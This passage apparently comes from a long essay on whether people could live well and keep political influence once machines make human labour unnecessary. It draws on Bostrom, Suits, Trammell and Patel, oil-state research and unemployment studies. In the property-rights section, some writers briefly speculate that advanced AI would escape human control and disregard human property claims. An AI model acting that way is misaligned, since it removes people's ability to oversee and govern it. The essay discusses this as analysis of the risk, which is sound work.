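Hammerton identifies a gap in this case. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life requires being oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. Fully redundant people couldn't meet that condition. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating the good might be enough, and he offers a theory of meaning on which it is. Hammerton finds the theory plausible but points out that Bostrom neither defends it systematically against its rivals nor explains how much pleasure or beauty would make up for a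 given loss of meaning. Bostrom therefore shows that a reasonable person could judge these lives very good, but not that everyone ought to.

### A life of games

Bostrom's artificial purposes closely resemble the games that Suits (1978) describes in *The Grasshopper*. Suits defines playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The book reverses Aesop's fable by making a hero of the grasshopper, who plays all summer while the ant stores food.

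His argument about utopia can be set out in four steps:

1. In a perfect world, machines supply everything that people now work to get.
2. Any activity that people do only for its result therefore loses its point.
3. Games keep theirs, because players choose the obstacles for the sake of overcoming them.
4. Playing games is therefore at the centre of the ideal life.

Steps 2 and 3 are convincing, since a cable car makes the climb pointless only for people who just wanted to reach the summit. Hurka (2019), in *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?*, says that Suits regarded successful players as the purest example of the achievement people yearn for. Since the result hardly matters, we are left to admire how the player reached it.

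Step 4 doesn't follow, because an activity isn't ideal just because it survives the loss of everything else. Games would also not be the only activity left. Two old friends talking on a bench are not overcoming unnecessary obstacles, and machines have not made their conversation pointless. Suits's Grasshopper also imagines people who can't bear to think that their lives are only games, and who persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better than those the machines provide.

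In a 2018 post on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, the Irish legal scholar John Danaher considers a weaker reading of Suits, on which a world of games is inevitable, not something people should aim for. The argument is that technology has always been a way of getting machines to do things for us, so perfect technology would leave nothing that we had to do. If so, the important question is how well people could live in such a world, and games need only be good enough.

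### Danaher's two utopias

In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) argues that work is bad for most people most of the time and that we should hasten its end. He is less enthusiastic about automating the rest of life. He says machines can block achievement, monopolise people's attention, manipulate them, make the world harder to understand, and turn people from agents who change things into passive recipients of benefits.

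Danaher considers two ways to limit this damage. In a *cyborg utopia*, people would merge with machines and so keep up with them. Vector's *Automation and Utopia*, a review of the book, says that people would then remain economically valuable because of their mental abilities. An enhanced chemist, for example, might still design drugs that no separate AI could design as cheaply. If so, human labour would still be necessary, and the cyborg option would prevent redundancy rather than show that people could live well with it. Danaher thinks this option is less desirable than it first appears, partly because of its practical and ethical risks.

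He prefers a *virtual utopia*, in which people withdraw into worlds of games and projects they have chosen. He uses "virtual" unusually broadly, since he thinks much of what we call reality is already virtual. This could be true of a chess title, for example, which exists only through agreed rules even though winning one takes real skill. *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* also addresses the criticism that withdrawing from work in this way would make people selfish and their lives poorer.

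Danaher's second utopia, a virtual one, addresses the worry about achievement better than the worry about manipulation. Whoever runs a virtual world could watch its players, distract them or change the rules. Players would therefore need some control over the machines that host their games.

### Do chosen goals have real stakes?

Critics can reply that all these goals are fake, because nobody needs a golf ball to reach the eighteenth hole the way a patient needs a surgeon. Bostrom answers that other people's wishes can create real reasons to act. Astral Codex Ten gives an extreme example, in which one person arranges to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The climb would then spare that person sadness, but the reviewer finds this solution a little gimmicky.

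He is right about that arrangement, because the climber could just ask her friend to cancel it. The bride's request is different because she wants her brother's own words whether or not he needs something to do, so relieving him of the task would not give her what she wants. Wishes like hers can give people real purposes, though probably not enough to fill a working week.

Bostrom also mentions places where machines would not rescue anybody, so a climber who fell would die. Astral Codex Ten responds favourably to this idea and raises the question of what should happen if the dying climber changes her mind. The question suggests that politics would be a better source of stakes than mountaineering. Even in a world of plenty, people would disagree about whether to allow such places, and their decision would determine whether some people lived or died. Only people who still governed themselves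 would have this source of purpose.

Astral Codex Ten doubts that sport would survive. If scientists could calculate how much each weightlifter would lift after two years of ideal training, a competition might hold no surprises. Organisers could forbid the calculation, but posthumans with different bodies would still have to agree on what counted as a fair contest. This is a serious problem for people who watch sport for suspense, but it matters less to slow runners who train all winter for a marathon they have no chance of winning.

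Many good lives already have modest stakes. An amateur choir can spend months on a requiem that the audience could hear sung better on a recording. People who want to save lives or change history would lose more, and no game would fully replace it. Their loss counts against a post-labour future, but most people have never had such a role.

### What people would lose by refusing automation

Refusing automation could also damage humanity's prospects. In *Book review* (2024), Bayesian Investor guesses that Bostrom described a hopeful future partly to reduce the risk of a "Butlerian Jihad", the revolt against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. If such a revolt succeeded permanently, humanity might suffer what Bostrom calls permanent stagnation, in which it survives but never reaches technological maturity.

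The argument is strongest against the view that labour should stay *necessary*. If machines able to do all human work are possible, a technologically mature civilisation could build them, and anyone who still worked would do so by choice. Except for work that people specifically want other people to do, labour could therefore stay necessary for ever only if humanity never reached technological maturity. A society could build the machines and still choose human teachers without stagnating, but it would not need their labour.

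This conclusion follows largely from Bostrom's definitions, and it doesn't show how much value would be lost. Suppose that curing a disease would take 50 years of human research, and that machines can do 95% of the work almost instantly. People could then finish the rest in two and a half years, so full automation would save only another two and a half years. Partial automation would therefore bring most of the benefit in this case, unless the remaining work was too hard for any human mind.

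It also matters which work people keep. In Restrepo's model, growth continues without human labour as long as machines take over the bottlenecks, such as science and energy. A country could reserve its courtrooms and hotels for human workers without holding back the rest of the economy. If it reserved scientific research for them, progress would depend on how many researchers it had and how fast they could think.

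Delay can still do harm if it leaves people exposed to danger. Bostrom points out that AI, if it goes well, could protect humanity against many other existential risks. Suppose that humanity faces a 0.1% risk of extinction each year and that fully automated research would end that risk. Waiting another 100 years would carry a risk of about 10%, and waiting 1,000 years a risk of about 63%. But if rushing to full automation added a 10% risk of its own, and a century of preparation would remove the added risk, waiting the century would barely change the total risk. These figures are invented, but they show that the danger of delay is a weak argument against a pause and a much stronger one against a permanent ban.

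A permanent ban would also need somebody to enforce it everywhere. Bostrom has written about a world authority that monitors everyone to stop them using dangerous technology, and he says he is unsure whether such surveillance would make the future better or worse. An authority strong enough to ban labour-saving machines for ever could cause a worse lock-in than the one it was meant to prevent. Without such an authority, later generations could lift the ban, and the stagnation would not be permanent.

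Defenders of a less automated world can find a good reply in Bostrom's own book. He imagines people who have reached the limits of development, and in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he compares their lives to a kaleidoscope, with endlessly new patterns inside fixed bounds. If their lives could be rich, then perhaps lives at a lower level of development could be too. This reply is persuasive about variety but much less so about disease, because no amount of variety would make up for the lack of a cure for dementia.

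### Leisure that rests on someone else's work

The leisured lives that people admire in history mostly depended on slaves or servants. Aristotle's philosopher, for example, had a steward to direct his slaves. If machines did the chores, everyone could have the free time that only masters had, and nobody would have to be enslaved to provide it.

The historical examples show what some people did with freedom from toil, but they are still weak evidence that people flourish when nobody needs them. Very few members of past leisure classes were in that position. An Athenian who helped to govern his city did something other citizens relied on, so he was labouring in the wide sense even if he did no manual work. The rich people who disappointed Keynes were those with an income but "no associations or duties or ties".

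Replacing servants with machines solves the moral problem only if the machines can't suffer. Aristotle called a ship's rudder a lifeless tool and its look-out a living one. A machine that could feel pain would have more in common with the look-out. Humans would no longer work, but other beings would work for them, perhaps with no more choice than a slave had.

Machine workers could be so numerous that even slight suffering among them would outweigh all human happiness. Suppose that ten billion people have lives worth 50 each, for a total of 500 billion, and that a trillion machine workers have lives slightly worse than nothing, at −1 each. The machines' suffering would then outweigh the human happiness by two to one. Even a 10% chance that the machines felt anything would reduce the expected value of this world by 100 billion, a fifth of the human total.

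One response is to build workers that feel nothing, though nobody knows whether such workers could do every kind of work or how to check that they feel nothing. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that the treatment of digital minds is one of the major problems humanity must solve to reach a good future. He added that consciousness may not be the only thing that gives a mind moral status.

Engineers might instead design machines to enjoy serving. Aristotle's false claim about natural slaves would then be true of a new kind of being. This is troubling because the makers would have chosen the machines' desires to suit themselves. It would be less troubling if the machines could refuse work and shared in what they produced. *The Grasshopper’s Error* (2015), which defends the idea that the best life is one played as a game, says the quality of that life depends partly on there being "no more people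 than players". If machine workers count as people, a world in which humans play and machines only serve would fall short by that standard too.

### A good future that people might not reach

These writers describe a good future without necessary labour in more detail than the example of the island with shared machines does, and their description also refutes the strict claim. Machines without feelings do the work, and people spend their time with friends, make and enjoy art, climb mountains, keep their traditions and argue over how to govern themselves. Metz's condition for meaning doesn't change this, because a life that lacks one source of value can still be rich in others.

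Bostrom deliberately sets aside the question of whether humanity would reach such a future. In his book, he assumes that people have already made AI safe, prevented its owners from using it to oppress others, and settled what they owe to digital minds. Keynes thought the arrival of his age of leisure would depend on controlling population, avoiding wars and civil conflict, trusting science with scientific matters, and saving enough to build up capital, but he included no condition about who would own the machines.

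## Whether ownership and political rights can replace labour as a source of influence

Ownership is the most obvious potential source of influence for people whose work is no longer needed. Shareholders can collect dividends and vote at annual meetings, and citizens can vote in elections, whether or not their labour is useful. If these rights remained effective in a post-labour economy, people could still steer their society without leverage as workers. But if institutions serve only the people they depend on, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, these rights might weaken soon after labour lost its value.

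### Why the rich have not ended up with everything

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute wealth or a shock such as a war destroys large fortunes. The rich save more of their income than the poor and earn better returns on their savings. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) concludes that Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about a future in which machines can do all the work.

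Trammell and Patel's main objection to his account of the past is that machines have always needed workers. Suppose a country's machines are worth $100 billion and earn their owners 10%, or $10 billion, a year. If the owners double the number of machines but can't find enough people to run them, the return might fall to 4%, leaving them with only $8 billion. Wages would rise, because each worker would have more equipment. If the return fell only to 8%, the owners would earn $16 billion and could keep getting richer relative to everyone else. Trammell and Patel think the past looked like the first case. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

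Full automation would remove this limit, because new machines would no longer need workers to run them. Owners could keep adding machines without the return falling much, and nothing would shift income back towards people who live on wages.

Those people would also start far behind. The poorer half of American households own about 1% of publicly traded shares, while the richest 1% own 54%. Poorer families that have wealth usually hold much of it in their home. Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house is almost uniquely unsuited to benefit from automation, since it isn't used to make computers, robots or energy. Until now, a poor family could catch up by earning and saving, and a poor country by putting its cheap labour to better use. Full automation would close off both routes, and an heir who squandered the family's capital could never earn it back.

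### How a growing fortune can lose influence

If ownership were distributed widely once, it would not stay that way. The table shows the wealth of two families that each start with $100,000 and reinvest everything they earn. One earns 5% a year after inflation and the other 8%.

| Years | Fortune at 5% | Fortune at 8% | Smaller fortune as part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 50% |
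| 25 | $339,000 | $685,000 | 33% |
| 50 | $1.15 million | $4.69 million | 20% |
| 100 | $13.2 million | $220 million | 6% |

After a century, one family is about 17 times as rich as the other, although the poorer one has about 130 times what it started with. If the two families owned all the shares in the company that ran the local port, in proportion to their wealth, the poorer family could block any decision at the start but none by the end.

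The two rates are invented, but there are reasons to expect a gap. Large investors can pay for better advice and buy into young companies before the public can. Trammell and Patel report that private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. AI might narrow the gap by giving small savers good advice cheaply or by pooling their money, though Trammell and Patel doubt it would disappear.

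Ben Thompson of Stratechery asks whether it matters who owns the robots if everybody's material wants are met. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth in a world where other people owned galaxies, provided politics were stable. The poorer family in the table also has no cause for complaint as a consumer. But Mowshowitz accepts that people are often right to fear inequality because wealth can buy power. A family's absolute wealth determines how well it lives, but its relative wealth matters more when rivals are bidding for the same newspaper or funding opposing candidates.

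### Taxing the machines

Trammell and Patel propose taxing capital itself, with higher rates for larger fortunes and especially for large inheritances. They think that, as long as democracy lasted, voters would support this more readily than today's taxes, because the state would no longer have to reward hard work and few people think heirs deserve their income.

The tax would have to be global, or nearly so. An investor with equal holdings in two countries might put all her new investment into the one with the lower tax. At a return of 5%, it would take about ten years for her to have twice as much there as in the other country, but at a return of 100% it would take at most one. Factories that run without workers could also move to empty deserts, international waters or space. A country that refused to join the tax might attract so much capital that it outgrew the others combined and could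 ignore their sanctions. Trammell and Patel have some hope, which they admit is tenuous, that AI systems could monitor and enforce an agreement.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) disputes both the forecast and the remedy. He argues that labour's share of income could fall to nothing only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if capital grew without limit until its income dwarfed what workers earned. The second requires new machines always to earn enough to cover their loss of value and give savers the return they want. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year because better models replace it, and savers want another 3%, each new machine must return 33% a year, however many machines already exist. If the return falls below that, capital stops growing while labour still earns something. Albrecht thinks capital's share could well settle at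 70% or 80%.

This is a good argument that labour's share would not fall to exactly zero, though his first route is weaker than it seems. In Restrepo's model, people and compute are perfect substitutes, yet the nurse still earns the value of the compute she saves, so labour's share vanishes only if compute keeps growing. Workers' influence depends on where the share stops falling. At 20% of national income, they would still have something to bargain with, but at 1% they would be as easy to ignore as the town's workers.

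Albrecht's objection to the tax is that savers can avoid it by saving less. If they insist on 5% after tax and the government takes half of the return, machines must earn 10% before tax. Nobody builds machines that would earn less, so workers end up with less equipment and lower wages. An international agreement can't prevent this, because the capital is never created.

But the argument covers only the wages workers would lose, not the money the tax would raise for them. In the town where workers earn $3 million and compute earns $300 million, even if a 10% tax drove away a third of the compute and halved wages, it would raise $20 million, while workers would lose $1.5 million in pay. Albrecht's warning is stronger at an earlier stage, when compute earns only $3 million. A 10% tax would then raise at most $300,000, and a 10% fall in wages would cancel the gain.

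Some economists prefer to tax consumption, which does less to discourage saving. Trammell and Patel accept that in a simple model of an automated economy, a flat consumption tax would cause no waste if the revenue were paid back in equal sums. But they object that a few people could still end up owning all the capital. People living on the proceeds of the tax would then have an income but no say in how the machines were used. Which tax is better therefore depends on whether its purpose is to support people or to spread control of capital.

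A public fund could also spread ownership. In ImpactAlpha's *Joseph Blasi*, Blasi, who studies employee ownership, suggests AI funds modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund. That fund invests the state's oil money and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* reports interest in public shareholdings from both Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, but points out that a stake in AI laboratories would not help much if their suppliers or customers made the profits.

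Alaska's experience shows how much such a dividend depends on politics. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend's funding, and each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Alaskans' claim to the dividend depended on the legislature, which made it easier to reduce than shares held in their own names. They could still vote against politicians who reduced it, and the next governor won office promising full payments, but the legislature has kept paying less than the old formula would give.

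Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, would rather keep labour valuable. They argue that companies invest too little in AI that extends human judgement and creates new tasks, and they consider nine policies that could change this, including tax reform and antitrust enforcement. Trammell and Patel call it hopeless to try to keep labour as a permanent bottleneck, because the more people earn, the more a company gains by replacing them. Their argument is persuasive about the very long run, but a policy that kept people in essential work for another thirty years would give them that much longer to bargain over ownership.

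### What keeps a property right in force

All these proposals assume that owners can keep what they own. Thompson finds it odd to imagine machines that can do everything but remain under human control and obey the property law of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that they would escape control altogether. If they stayed under control, he expects that abundance would change what people mean by property.

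Mowshowitz extends this objection by listing assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated, including that humans remain the main holders of capital and that governments respect property claims of any size forever. He argues that if AI systems can own property, the best investors among them will gradually acquire nearly everything, but that if they can't, they will struggle to do business at all. He also notes that Trammell and Patel's essay is about the permanence of fortunes but ends by asking governments to take part of them. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on property law when facing a superintelligence to waving a crayon-written claim of ownership "at the sea".

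The objection doesn't depend on superintelligence. In 1972 Idi Amin gave most of Uganda's Asian minority 90 days to leave. They owned much of the country's commerce, but they had few votes and no soldiers, and Amin's government and its supporters took over their businesses. Owning shares would give no better protection to people whose labour is no longer needed if the officials who enforced their ownership turned against them.

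Owners have some leverage when a government wants them to keep investing. In an economy that grows by adding machines, driving savers away would slow growth, so a sensible ruler might leave large fortunes alone. Small owners could benefit too if they held the same kind of shares as large ones, because a law cancelling their shares would worry other shareholders. But Trammell and Patel mention that the state could own all the capital itself and let AI entrepreneurs compete to manage it. A government with that option would not need private savers, rich or poor.

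Property can increase people's political influence only if they already have some. Ownership can therefore replace labour as a source of influence only if the votes and courts that protect it remain effective when human labour is no longer needed.

### Power to produce and power to disrupt

Trammell and Patel think ownership and political rights could survive without necessary human labour. In their view, power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production, and the ability to destroy might stay widespread after the ability to produce had become concentrated. They don't want anyone to be able to cripple the world, but they suggest that a society could deliberately give its people enough power to demand a say. They compare this to going to the gym, which people did to stay fit once machines had taken over heavy labour.

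Jan Kulveit, who has written on gradual disempowerment, disagrees. Mowshowitz reports his view that people's share of useful capacity for violence would fall to nothing along with their share of capital, so their threats would stop working. A government that runs on machines would also have less to fear from weapons that mainly harm humans, and if it did fear them, it would have a reason to confine its people.

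Relying on threats would be dangerous even if it worked. If a million people could each cause a catastrophe, and on average one of them did so each year, there would be at least one catastrophe in about 63% of years. Milder powers, such as the ability to block a port or cut off a data centre's electricity, would be much safer, but a state with enough machines could protect ports and power lines. To replace labour, votes would therefore have to influence governments without a threat behind them, so it matters how governments behave when they don't depend on their voters.

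### What oil states show

The best available evidence comes from rentier states, which rely mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on their people's work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 on a scale from 0 (most authoritarian) to 10 (most democratic). He controlled for income, religion, membership of the OECD group of rich countries, and how democratic each state had been five years earlier. A country that depended on oil exports as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 scored about 1.5 points lower because of its oil.

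Ross also tested possible reasons for oil's apparent effect on democracy. Countries that raised more of their revenue through taxes on people and companies were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the apparent effect of oil by 17%. Government spending accounted for about 7% of the effect and military spending for about 6%. Exports of food and other crops, which employ far more people and bring governments less money, did not harm democracy. These results fit the theory that governments listen to people whose money or work they need, but taxes explain only a small part of the effect of oil, and the effect of taxes on democracy disappeared within two or three years. Ross also cites the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led to demands for democracy.

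A deeper problem is that oil-rich countries may differ from others in lasting ways unrelated to oil. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each country only with itself at other times, a method called fixed effects. When Ross tried it, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo applied the method in 2011 to data going back to 1800 and found no tendency for oil to hold back democracy. They judged that natural resources might have done political harm in only eight of 53 countries that relied on them.

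Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that oil's relationship with democratisation depends on the period. They note that no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person a year before 1918. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, other countries became democratic more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often as countries producing at least $500 worth of oil per person. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil industries and began to receive profits that had gone to foreign companies. Their result holds with fixed effects. They also object that Haber and Menaldo checked whether resource-rich countries had become more democratic, but not whether other countries had done so faster.

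Ross was defending his own earlier work, so independent support is valuable. In *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, Lall (2017) re-estimated seven studies after using a standard statistical method to fill gaps in their data. On average, nearly a quarter of the values were missing, and dictatorships were more likely to have gaps. Lall then found consistent evidence across the studies that oil has harmed democracy, but only since the nationalisations, by prolonging dictatorships and making democracies less stable. The studies cover overlapping countries and years, so their results are not independent of one another. Some researchers also remain unconvinced. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy.

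On balance, the evidence supports a harmful political effect of oil since about 1980. The oil industry employed relatively few people both before and after nationalisation, but nationalisation gave governments the money directly, which made them less dependent on taxing their people. This suggests that who receives the machines' income would matter a great deal in a post-labour economy. A government that owned the machines would resemble an oil state more closely than one that had to tax millions of shareholders. This is a problem for public AI funds, unless citizens own them in a way that the government can't easily change.

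### From Norway to the Gulf

Norway is the usual counterexample, since oil made it rich and left its democracy intact. It had strong democratic institutions before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it saves most of the revenue in a national fund. In Ross's model, oil harms democracy less in richer countries, which suggests that Norway's wealth protected it as well. He calculated that discovering an oil field producing $10 billion a year would cause a country of 20 million people to lose about 0.93 points on the democracy scale within five years if its income was $800 per person, but only 0.16 points if its income was $8,000. A rich democracy that automated its economy would start from a position more like Norway's than Nigeria's. But Norway still depends on its nurses, soldiers and shipbuilders, and it pays for most public spending by taxing the rest of the economy, so the survival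 of its democracy after an oil windfall doesn't show that a democracy could survive the end of necessary labour.

The Gulf monarchies come closer to the case that worries people. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, citizens make up only about a tenth of the population, and foreigners do most of the work. Citizens receive free health care, cheap housing and well-paid government jobs, but they have little say in how they are governed. They seem to be relatively disempowered, but not absolutely. Kuwait's citizens had more influence, through an elected assembly with real power to question ministers, until the emir suspended it in 2024 for up to four years.

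The foreign workers complicate the argument that labour brings influence. Gulf economies would stop without them, yet they cannot vote, and for decades many could not change jobs without their employer's permission. Any one of them is easy to replace and deport. Citizens live far better, although their labour matters much less. Citizenship, family ties and the rulers' fear of unrest evidently give them some influence. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, for example, Saudi Arabia promised its people about $130 billion in new spending.

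But a ruler who can bring in foreign soldiers may not need to buy off protesters. In the same year, Saudi troops and Emirati police entered Bahrain to support its monarchy while Bahrain's own forces, which included many foreign recruits, crushed mass protests. Foreign recruits with no relatives among the protesters are the nearest existing equivalent of machine soldiers.

Oil states are an imperfect guide in other ways. They still need officials, soldiers and foreign workers, who could refuse to cooperate, so a fully automated state might be harder to restrain. But most oil states were already authoritarian when the oil money arrived, so studies of them show more about why dictatorships last than about how established democracies lose their freedom. Lall's result on unstable democracies is more relevant, but those democracies also needed workers.

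### Why people got the vote

Historians and economists offer several explanations for why voting rights arose. If they arose because rulers needed or feared people, the rights might disappear once that need and fear had gone.

The best-known explanation for why elites extended the vote is fear of revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that they did so when the poor could credibly threaten revolution. In 1831, after the House of Lords rejected a bill to reform Parliament, rioters burned Nottingham Castle and part of Bristol, and the bill passed the following year. Elites could have offered cheaper bread instead, but the rioters would have expected the price to rise again after they went home, whereas the vote is harder to withdraw. Trammell and Patel summarise a related argument that industrialisation spread democracy by giving economic power to workers who could easily organise, and that people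 might lose the vote if they lose that power.

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory implies that an elite with reliable machine police would have no reason to extend the vote any further. It doesn't imply that existing rights would vanish at once, since the vote was valuable because it outlasted the unrest that won it. In the theory, democracy ends when an elite would gain more from a coup than it would lose. Heavy taxes on capital would increase the gain. The elite would also lose less if no one worked in the factories, because a coup would be less likely to shut them down. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect that people could secure large transfers from a few owners by voting.

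Another explanation is that states gave the vote to people they needed as soldiers. Campaigners in Sweden demanded "one man, one gun, one vote". Britain gave the vote to almost all men over 21 in 1918, and to servicemen from the age of 19. If this is right, an army of machines would remove one reason for keeping everyone's rights. But Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the young men it no longer called up. That is mildly encouraging, though both countries still recruited their soldiers from the public and either could have needed conscripts again.

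Rulers also granted representation in return for taxes. English kings summoned parliaments because they couldn't easily collect money from people who refused to pay. If the same logic held when a few AI companies paid nearly all the tax, a government would bargain with them and could ignore everyone else. Taxation explains the rise of parliaments better than it explains votes for the poor. Most of the British workers who gained the vote in 1867 and 1884 paid no income tax, although they paid duties on goods like beer and tea.

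None of these explanations implies that doing necessary labour is enough to secure political rights. Women had always done work that every society needed, but no self-governing country let them vote in national elections until New Zealand did in 1893. Black men in Louisiana gained the vote after the American Civil War, and landowners still needed them to grow cotton and sugar. But a new state constitution cut the number of registered Black voters from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900. Federal troops had left the South two decades earlier, and nobody with enough force to protect those voters was willing to do so.

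Party competition may offer more hope. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives gave many urban workers the vote in 1867 partly to outmanoeuvre the Liberals. Politicians who compete in real elections have a reason to court every voter, including people who do no work and pose no threat. This could preserve political rights as long as the losing side agrees to leave office. If a defeated president refused to leave in a labour-free state, the outcome would depend on whom the automated police and army obeyed.

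### Pensioners and other people without jobs

British pensioners show how much influence people without jobs can have. Since 2011, governments have generally raised the basic state pension each year by the highest of average earnings growth, inflation and 2.5%.

Workers' taxes pay for most state pensions. If workers accept this mainly because they expect to grow old themselves, other people without jobs should get less generous support. This happened in Britain, which froze most working-age benefits from 2016 to 2020 while the state pension kept rising. Both groups could vote, but few workers expected to spend years on benefits, and many believed that pensioners had earned their money. Claimants were also less likely to vote than pensioners, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from workers' greater sympathy for pensioners.

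Voters also can't obtain money that a government doesn't have. After 2010, Greek governments repeatedly cut pensions as a condition of international loans, even though older voters were numerous and angry. A shortage of money would be less of a problem in a post-labour economy, which could be enormously rich, but the people who controlled the money might refuse to pay.

In one respect, people without work would be in a stronger position than pensioners are today. Pensioners are a minority and need the consent of a working majority. In a post-labour economy, almost the entire electorate would live on transfers or investments, and only a few owners would lose from larger transfers. If elections still decided what the state did, that majority would win easily. Pensioners therefore provide some evidence that political rights can substitute for labour, but they can't show that those rights would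 remain effective without it, because every state that now pays pensions still depends on workers, officials and soldiers.

### Evidence that would favour each side

The Gulf states could provide the most revealing test of the view that institutions serve those they need. If these states replaced their foreign workers, and later their soldiers and police, with machines, their rulers would depend on other people less than any government in history has. If the rulers cut citizens' benefits in the following years, while the state could still easily afford them, that would support the view. It would be much harder to defend if the benefits continued for decades, and especially if citizens gained more say over their rulers.

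Evidence from established democracies would bear more directly on what voters there can expect. Confidence in ownership and political rights should rise if:

- governments keep taxing income from machines after the owners threaten to leave;
- small investors earn about the same returns as large ones;
- automated police and armed forces obey courts that rule against the government;
- people with no job and no working relatives keep their benefits through a recession.

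Confidence that ownership and political rights can replace labour as a source of influence should fall if politicians pay less attention to voters in the most automated places, even after researchers account for differences in income. It should also fall if capital flight defeats one tax after another, or if a government uses machines to break up a protest after human police have refused. Some of this evidence might come too late to act on, because people could learn that their political influence had depended on their labour only after that labour was no longer needed.

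## How people fare when their work is not needed

People could keep their income and their votes and still live badly because nobody needed their work. Philosophers mostly address this worry by asking what a good life requires, while psychologists and economists have spent nearly a century studying people who lost their jobs, retired or received money they hadn't worked for. Losing a job usually takes away pay, respect, a structured day and the sense of being needed all at once, so the most useful studies separate the effect of not feeling needed from the effects of the other losses.

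### Marienthal

In 1929 a textile factory closed in Marienthal, a village of about 1,500 people near Vienna, and left almost every family without work. Ten psychologists began fieldwork there about two years later. They handed out clothes and ran sewing and gymnastics classes so as not to arrive as reporters. Among other material, they collected records on 478 families, the life histories of 62 people and time sheets from 80 (Migrant Knowledge, 2020).

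The villagers had far more free time than before but did less with it. *An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932) reported that library loans fell by half and that people stopped reading the newspaper even when it was free. The presents on children's Christmas lists were worth 1.5 schillings on average, compared with 4 schillings in villages with less unemployment.

They were also desperately poor, living on about one schilling a day each, and half of their suppers were just coffee and a little bread. Lazarsfeld sorted the villagers by attitude and found that the 14% he called unbroken had an average monthly income of 34 schillings, the 47% who were resigned had 30, and the 39% who were broken had 23. Perhaps the more energetic villagers found more money, but hunger could also explain much of the apathy.

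The best evidence on being needed comes from the village's women. *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel's book about the study, reports that men crossed the main street more slowly than women and stopped more often. The researchers, who timed them from a hidden spot, concluded that the women were unpaid rather than unemployed, because they still had households to run. The women were as poor as the men, but their families still relied on their labour. But housework also gave the women's days a structure, and the men may have lost more status, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

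Unemployment probably carried less stigma than usual in Marienthal, since hardly anyone there had a working neighbour to look down on them. But the villagers still lived in a country where men were expected to earn a living.

### What employment supplies besides pay

Marie Jahoda, one of the Marienthal team, later argued that employment meets five needs besides money. It gives people a timetable, contact with others outside the family, a share in a collective purpose, status, and regular activity. Collective purpose is the closest of these to being needed, since it means feeling useful to other people. Jahoda thought that hobbies and volunteering could meet some of these needs but seldom replace a job.

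Paul, Scholl and colleagues tested this account in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (2023) by combining 106 studies, mostly from rich countries. The first two columns of figures show how much more employed people reported having of each good. These gaps are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. A gap of 0.5 means that the average employed person scored higher than about 69% of the other group. The last column shows how strongly each good predicts mental health when the other five stay the same.

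| Good | Gap with the unemployed | Gap with the retired | Link to mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.73 | No clear gap | 0.20 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Timetable | 0.59 | No clear gap | 0.15 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Feeling useful predicts mental health about as well as having a timetable and slightly less well than having enough money. This supports the view that people suffer when nobody needs them, but the causation may run the other way, because depressed people often feel useless whatever they do. Paul and colleagues used only one measurement from each study, so they couldn't tell which came first. The six goods together explained 19% of the variation in mental health.

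Homemakers did not differ significantly from employed people on any of the six. One explanation is that their families need them, so they have most of what a job provides apart from the wage. Paul and colleagues suggest instead that many homemakers are on parental leave and still think of themselves as having an occupation. The samples were too small to decide between these explanations.

### How much of the harm does unemployment cause?

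Unemployed people have clearly worse mental health than people with jobs. Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues, in *The Relationship between Unemployment and Wellbeing*, cite an earlier meta-analysis that put the gap at 0.54 standard deviations, which would make the average unemployed person more distressed than about 71% of employed people. In the same analysis, studies that followed people as they lost their jobs found that distress rose by only 0.19 standard deviations.

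The newest review, *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment* (Sterud, Lunde and colleagues, 2025), combined 38 studies that followed people over time and also arrived at the smaller figure of 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.30. On that estimate, the average unemployed person has more symptoms than about 58% of employed people. Symptoms eased after people found new jobs. Sterud and colleagues rated the certainty of all these results as low.

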